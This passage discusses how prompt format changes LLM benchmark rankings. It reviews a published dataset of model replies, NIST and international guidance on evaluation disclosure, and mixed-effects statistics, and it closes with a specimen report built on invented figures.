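An evaluator can also reuse published results. Habba and colleagues published about 250 million replies from five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, covering 100 questions from each of 78 datasets. Producing them took about 5,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, which would cost more than $25,000 to rent. Each record includes the reply, the probabilities of its tokens, and the score. With these data, an evaluator can simulate a testing plan before spending anything, for example by checking how often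 10 random formats give the same winner as all 6,552.

Habba and colleagues used the data to compare ways of finding a good prompt. Choosing the best value for each part of the prompt separately worked better than taking the best complete prompt seen so far, a method that became reliable only after tens of millions of replies. This result is more hopeful than that of Sclar and colleagues, who found that few parts predict accuracy on their own. Habba and colleagues also found that few-shot examples consistently narrowed the range of scores, though it often stayed above 20 points.

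The dataset is a limited guide to current leaderboards. It started with small models, though it now includes results for Llama-3.3-70B, and all its questions are multiple-choice. Its scorer picks the option closest in meaning to the reply, so every reply is matched to an option. A stricter parser would reject some of those replies, and the dataset's scores do not show how often.

### What the standards ask for

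Official guidance mostly recommends that evaluators disclose their prompt, and seldom that they vary it. The US standards institute published its voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, as a draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The international network's document still cited this first draft in July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared.

The draft comes close to asking for tests in several formats. It advises evaluators to document their protocol settings, share evaluation details and qualify their claims. It also discusses sensitivity analyses and warns that an ordinary statistical analysis may leave out prompt format, even though format can cause random or systematic variation. But an evaluator can heed this warning by adding a cautionary sentence to the report, without testing a second format.

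Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticised this gap. It asked NIST to recommend that evaluators systematically vary prompts, data formats and the order of fields, and report how much the results change. It also asked for several runs of each task to be a basic requirement rather than optional. Its evidence came from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, in which agents often coped with real technical faults, such as a service timing out, but could fail when the same request was worded differently.

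That evidence concerns wording more than layout, and it shows that agents are unreliable, not that rankings reverse. But the proposal from Princeton University would produce the data needed to check for reversals if evaluators applied the same changes to every model. The objection is cost, which the draft itself lists as a design principle. Testing a modest random sample of formats would meet much of that objection on question-and-answer benchmarks, but not for agents, which can take hours to complete one task.

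A second NIST publication supplies suitable statistics but does not apply them to format. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the abilities of models and the difficulty of questions together. They applied them to 22 models on three benchmarks. In a simple version, the log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are

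ability of the model − difficulty of the question

The method also estimates how much the questions vary in difficulty, and separates that variation from inconsistent answers to the same question. In NIST's example from BIG-bench Hard, models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but their answers to each question were more consistent on the table problems.

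If an evaluator has recorded the format of each run, the same method can include two more terms, one for the format and one for the interaction between model and format. The interaction term would estimate s, though in log-odds rather than points. The method would work even if each model had answered only some of the questions in each format. As NIST acknowledges, mixed models depend on more assumptions than simple averages do, though they offer some ways to check those assumptions.

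The international network's document, published in July 2026, is the most detailed of the three on disclosure. The network asks evaluators to keep full logs of what each model received and wrote, along with the prompt templates, scoring settings, code version and provider. It also asks them to record which settings they tried and discarded, and why. It asks for uncertainty estimates and several trials of each question, but repeated trials with an identical prompt measure only the randomness of the replies. In its guidance on running evaluations, the network does not ask for the final score in more than one prompt format.

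The network met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) says the preliminary consensus from that meeting reflects many of NIST's own efforts. This overlap helps explain why the network's document resembles NIST's draft. Both documents are strong on record-keeping and leave the same gap.

Aali and colleagues want public leaderboards to go beyond disclosing their prompts and report performance under several prompts, so that readers can see how much a conclusion depends on the choice of prompt. Disclosing the exact prompt would still be progress, because outsiders could at least repeat the test in other formats.

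### A specimen report

A report that meets both requests can be short. The example below uses invented figures for two models on a benchmark of 10,000 four-option questions.

- *Formats:* 20, drawn at random from 192 before either model ran. The 192 combine four sets of labels, three ways to punctuate them, two separators between options, two separators after field names and four rotations of the options. The full list and the random seed are public.
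- *Scorer:* The models write out their reasoning and answer. A parser looks for an option's label or text on the last line, and an unreadable reply counts as wrong.
- *Search:* For the "own best format" row, the evaluator compared the same 20 formats for each model on 1,000 separate questions.
- *Records:* All prompts, replies and settings are public.

| Result | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
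| Mean score over the 20 formats | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| Lowest score | 71.6 | 76.3 |
| Highest score | 81.2 | 78.0 |
| Spread | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Readable replies, average | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Readable replies, lowest format | 91.5% | 99.1% |
| Formats in which the model wins | 14 (70%) | 6 (30%) |
| Own best format | 80.6 | 77.8 |
| Harness's default format, run separately | 80.1 | 76.9 |

*Mean lead of Model X: 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 2.4, allowing for both formats and questions.*

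An ordinary leaderboard would print only the last row of the table, where Model X leads by 3.2 points. An error bar that covers only the choice of questions would extend less than a point either side. Averaged over the 20 formats, the lead is about a third as large and could be zero. In this example, the lead's standard deviation across formats is 2.5 points, so its standard error from formats is 2.5/√20, or about 0.55. The choice of questions contributes another 0.35. The combined standard error is √(0.55² + 0.35²) = 0.65, and the interval extends about twice that far in each direction.

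Model X's 14 wins are not decisive either. If each model were equally likely to win any given format, one of them would win at least 14 of the 20 about 12% of the time.

The parse rates help explain X's lowest score, 71.6, which came from the format where the parser could read only 91.5% of X's replies. Of those, 78.3% were correct. If the unreadable replies were about as accurate as the others, a more tolerant parser would have raised the score to about 78, ahead of Y. The evaluator can check this assumption by reading a sample of the rejected replies.

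A team that plans to tune its prompt has reason to choose Model X, which leads by 2.8 points when each model uses its best format. A company whose software passes along prompts in many formats and needs machine-readable answers may prefer Model Y, whose score never fell below 76.3.
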